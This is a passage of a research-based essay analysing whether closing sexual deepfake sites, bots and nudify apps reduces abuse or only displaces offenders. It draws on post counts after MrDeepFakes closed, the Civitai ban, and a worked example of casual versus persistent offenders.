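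Offenders who move to Signal, which is built for private conversations, also lose Telegram's bots and searchable public channels. A group of friends can easily move its pictures there, but a bot's operator cannot bring his customers along, and a boy who has never joined a humiliation room is less likely to come across one. The move may therefore make the remaining rooms both smaller and harder for police to enter.

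### The end of MrDeepFakes

The best measurements of whether offenders move elsewhere come from outside South Korea. MrDeepFakes was a website where people shared sexual deepfakes, mostly of celebrities, and bought custom ones through its forums. Researchers had called it "the most prominent and mainstream marketplace" for such material, according to CBS News' *AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down*.

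In February 2018, Reddit closed a deepfake forum with more than 90,000 subscribers, and many of them moved to MrDeepFakes, Ding and colleagues write. The site was started because of the ban and opened a week after it.

MrDeepFakes closed in early May 2025. NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) quotes a notice on the site that blamed data loss and said "a critical service provider has terminated service permanently". The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier, but nobody has confirmed that this was why the provider withdrew.

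Cuevas and Ribeiro counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on three other sites, the anonymous message board 4chan and two pornography forums that they call Website A and Website B. To estimate what would have happened without the new law and the closure, they combined other pornographic sections of the same site into a weighted average that had closely followed the deepfake section beforehand. Any gap between the two afterwards was the estimated effect.

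They then checked whether the gap could be chance by repeating the calculation for each of the other sections, which neither event should have affected. The last column shows the deepfake section's rank among all the sections, based on how sharply each departed from its own estimate.

| Section | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
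| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |

These are large changes. The 4chan section received roughly 10,000 posts in an average week and Website A's deepfake section about 1,500. The table shows no sign that the closure and the new law together reduced how many deepfakes people made on these sites.

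It is less clear that MrDeepFakes users caused the rise. Activity on Website A began rising in mid-March, about seven weeks before the closure. Cuevas and Ribeiro suggest that users may have been anticipating the American law or reacting to a British online safety deadline in March. 4chan was offline for 11 days in April, which makes its trend harder to interpret. Ranking first out of ten would also happen by chance one time in ten. On Website B, the "AI-generated" label can also cover pictures of invented people, and the two sections more likely to show real people did not change significantly.

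Better AI tools could also have produced the same pattern. If image generators improved in 2025, deepfake sections would have grown faster than ordinary pornography sections even if MrDeepFakes had stayed open. Comparing the two cannot rule this out, because the new tools would have affected the ordinary sections much less.

The size of the growth supports this explanation. MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, according to *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025), as cited by Cuevas and Ribeiro. Website A alone gained more than five times that many posts a week. It also gained about 2,550 newly active contributors in 23 weeks, while only 1,880 people had ever contributed to MrDeepFakes. Some of the newly active contributors were returning users, since anyone who had been silent for two months counted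 as newly active, and the sites may define a post differently. Even so, people leaving MrDeepFakes could account for only part of the increase.

The closure may still have helped the women in the site's videos. The videos disappeared from what Han and colleagues described as the top search result for celebrity sexual deepfakes. Copies surely survive elsewhere, but someone searching out of curiosity is less likely to find them. Cuevas and Ribeiro counted posts and contributors, not viewers, so their results cannot show whether the audience shrank.

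Displacement can also change who gets hurt. MrDeepFakes officially allowed only celebrities as targets, though some private individuals appeared there too. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) notes that 4chan has no such rule. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's request section, Cuevas and Ribeiro found that 86 percent asked for a sexual fake. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. If people who once made fakes of actresses begin filling these requests, closing a celebrity site could harm women like those targeted in the Korean chat rooms.

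### Payments, hosting, advertising and app stores

Closing websites one at a time leaves the businesses behind them untouched. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined 20 websites that sold nudification. According to a summary by Fontana and colleagues, many of the sites targeted women, and some could place the person in sexual positions as well as undress her. Nudify tools need outside services to reach customers, run and collect money. Ding and colleagues list these services, which include search engines, advertising platforms, app stores, hosting companies and payment processors. If one of these companies withdraws its service, many tools may be affected at once.

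Losing a single provider helped shut down MrDeepFakes after seven years, but operators can resist this kind of pressure. Cuevas and Ribeiro found that Website A used several domain registrars, rotated the companies that direct traffic to it, and had infrastructure associated with Belize. It offered no formal way to request removal.

Pressing payment companies to cut off operators has a similar weakness, because operators can switch to cryptocurrency, as the Korean bots had already done. Having to pay in cryptocurrency may still deter a schoolboy who has never bought any, but the bots also offer free images, so he can avoid paying.

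The ban on models of real people at Civitai, a site for sharing image models, gives a rough measure of displacement. Users moved files to Hugging Face equal in number to about one in seven of the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. The rest may still be on private computers or smaller sites, but they became harder for a newcomer to find.

A ban also has to cover files that look harmless. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examined the rewards that Civitai users offered for custom work. Of 321 requests for deepfakes of real people, 289 targeted women, and 297 were in the "safe for work" category. A ban on only openly sexual requests would have missed more than nine in ten of these requests, although buyers could later use some of the resulting files to make sexual images.

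Investigators have found more than 100 nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores, according to *It Takes a Forum* (2026). Removing them should mean that fewer people find them by accident, including teenagers who may trust what they see in an app store. But these tools typically run on websites or through Telegram bots, so customers who already know a tool's name can often go to it directly. Forum members also share links and promote particular tools, which partly replaces advertising.

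Lawsuits can reach operators that stores and payment companies cannot. Ding and colleagues list court cases against nudify apps in the United States, where state attorneys general have also written to search engines and payment companies. The two deepfake sites American authorities seized under the Take It Down Act now show seizure notices, according to ThaiCERT's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Deepfake Non-Consensual Intimate Image Websites*. A list of closed sites does not show how many customers stopped. To find out, researchers would need to count visits to the closed tools and their rivals over the same weeks.

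The closure of two large sex advertising sites in 2018 is a discouraging precedent. They closed within weeks after the US Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking, but Cuevas and Ribeiro cite research showing that advertisements and visits to offshore sites rose significantly within months. People who post sex ads do it as a business, though, so they have more reason to persist than a boy who makes deepfakes to amuse his friends.

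### Who gives up and who moves on

Casual offenders may give up when a tool closes, because most of them seem to make little effort. Fontana and colleagues' figures for Grok give this view some support. Apart from the nine most active users, the 830 users in their sample averaged about 1.5 conversations with sexualised images each. The true average is higher because this was only a sample, but many people apparently used the feature because it was readily available. Some of them would not look for a replacement. The piracy research that Kamachee and colleagues cite also supports this view.

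However, casual offenders can rely on other people's skill and persistence. A boy who loses access to a bot can ask a stranger on a forum to make the fake, and people on 4chan fill such requests without obvious payment. Members of the Korean chat rooms made fakes for one another. One determined maker can therefore supply many casual offenders, as the man with 112 customers did.

Closing a tool can stop some offenders and send others to another tool, so the measured effect depends on whether one counts users or images. In an invented example, a tool has 1,000 casual users who make two images each and 50 persistent users who make 100 each. When it closes, 70 percent of the casual users give up and everyone else finds a replacement.

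| | Offenders before | Offenders after | Images before | Images after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 1,000 | 300 | 2,000 | 600 |
| Persistent | 50 | 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | 1,050 | 350 | 7,000 | 5,600 |

The number of offenders falls by two-thirds, but the number of images by only a fifth. A researcher who counted posts, as Cuevas and Ribeiro did, could easily miss the drop in offenders, especially if the persistent users were also making more images each month. But the number of victims could fall by more than a fifth if the 700 people who gave up had each targeted a different classmate, while the persistent users had made most of their images of the same few singers.

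When offenders want to humiliate someone they know, closing the easy routes is probably worth doing even if determined offenders switch to other routes. It would help most where the next route is more dangerous for the offender. A boy who switches from one free bot to another faces no added risk, but if he has to order from a stranger, he must send a photograph, pay, and trust that person to keep no records. When police caught the man with 112 customers, they arrested the customers too.
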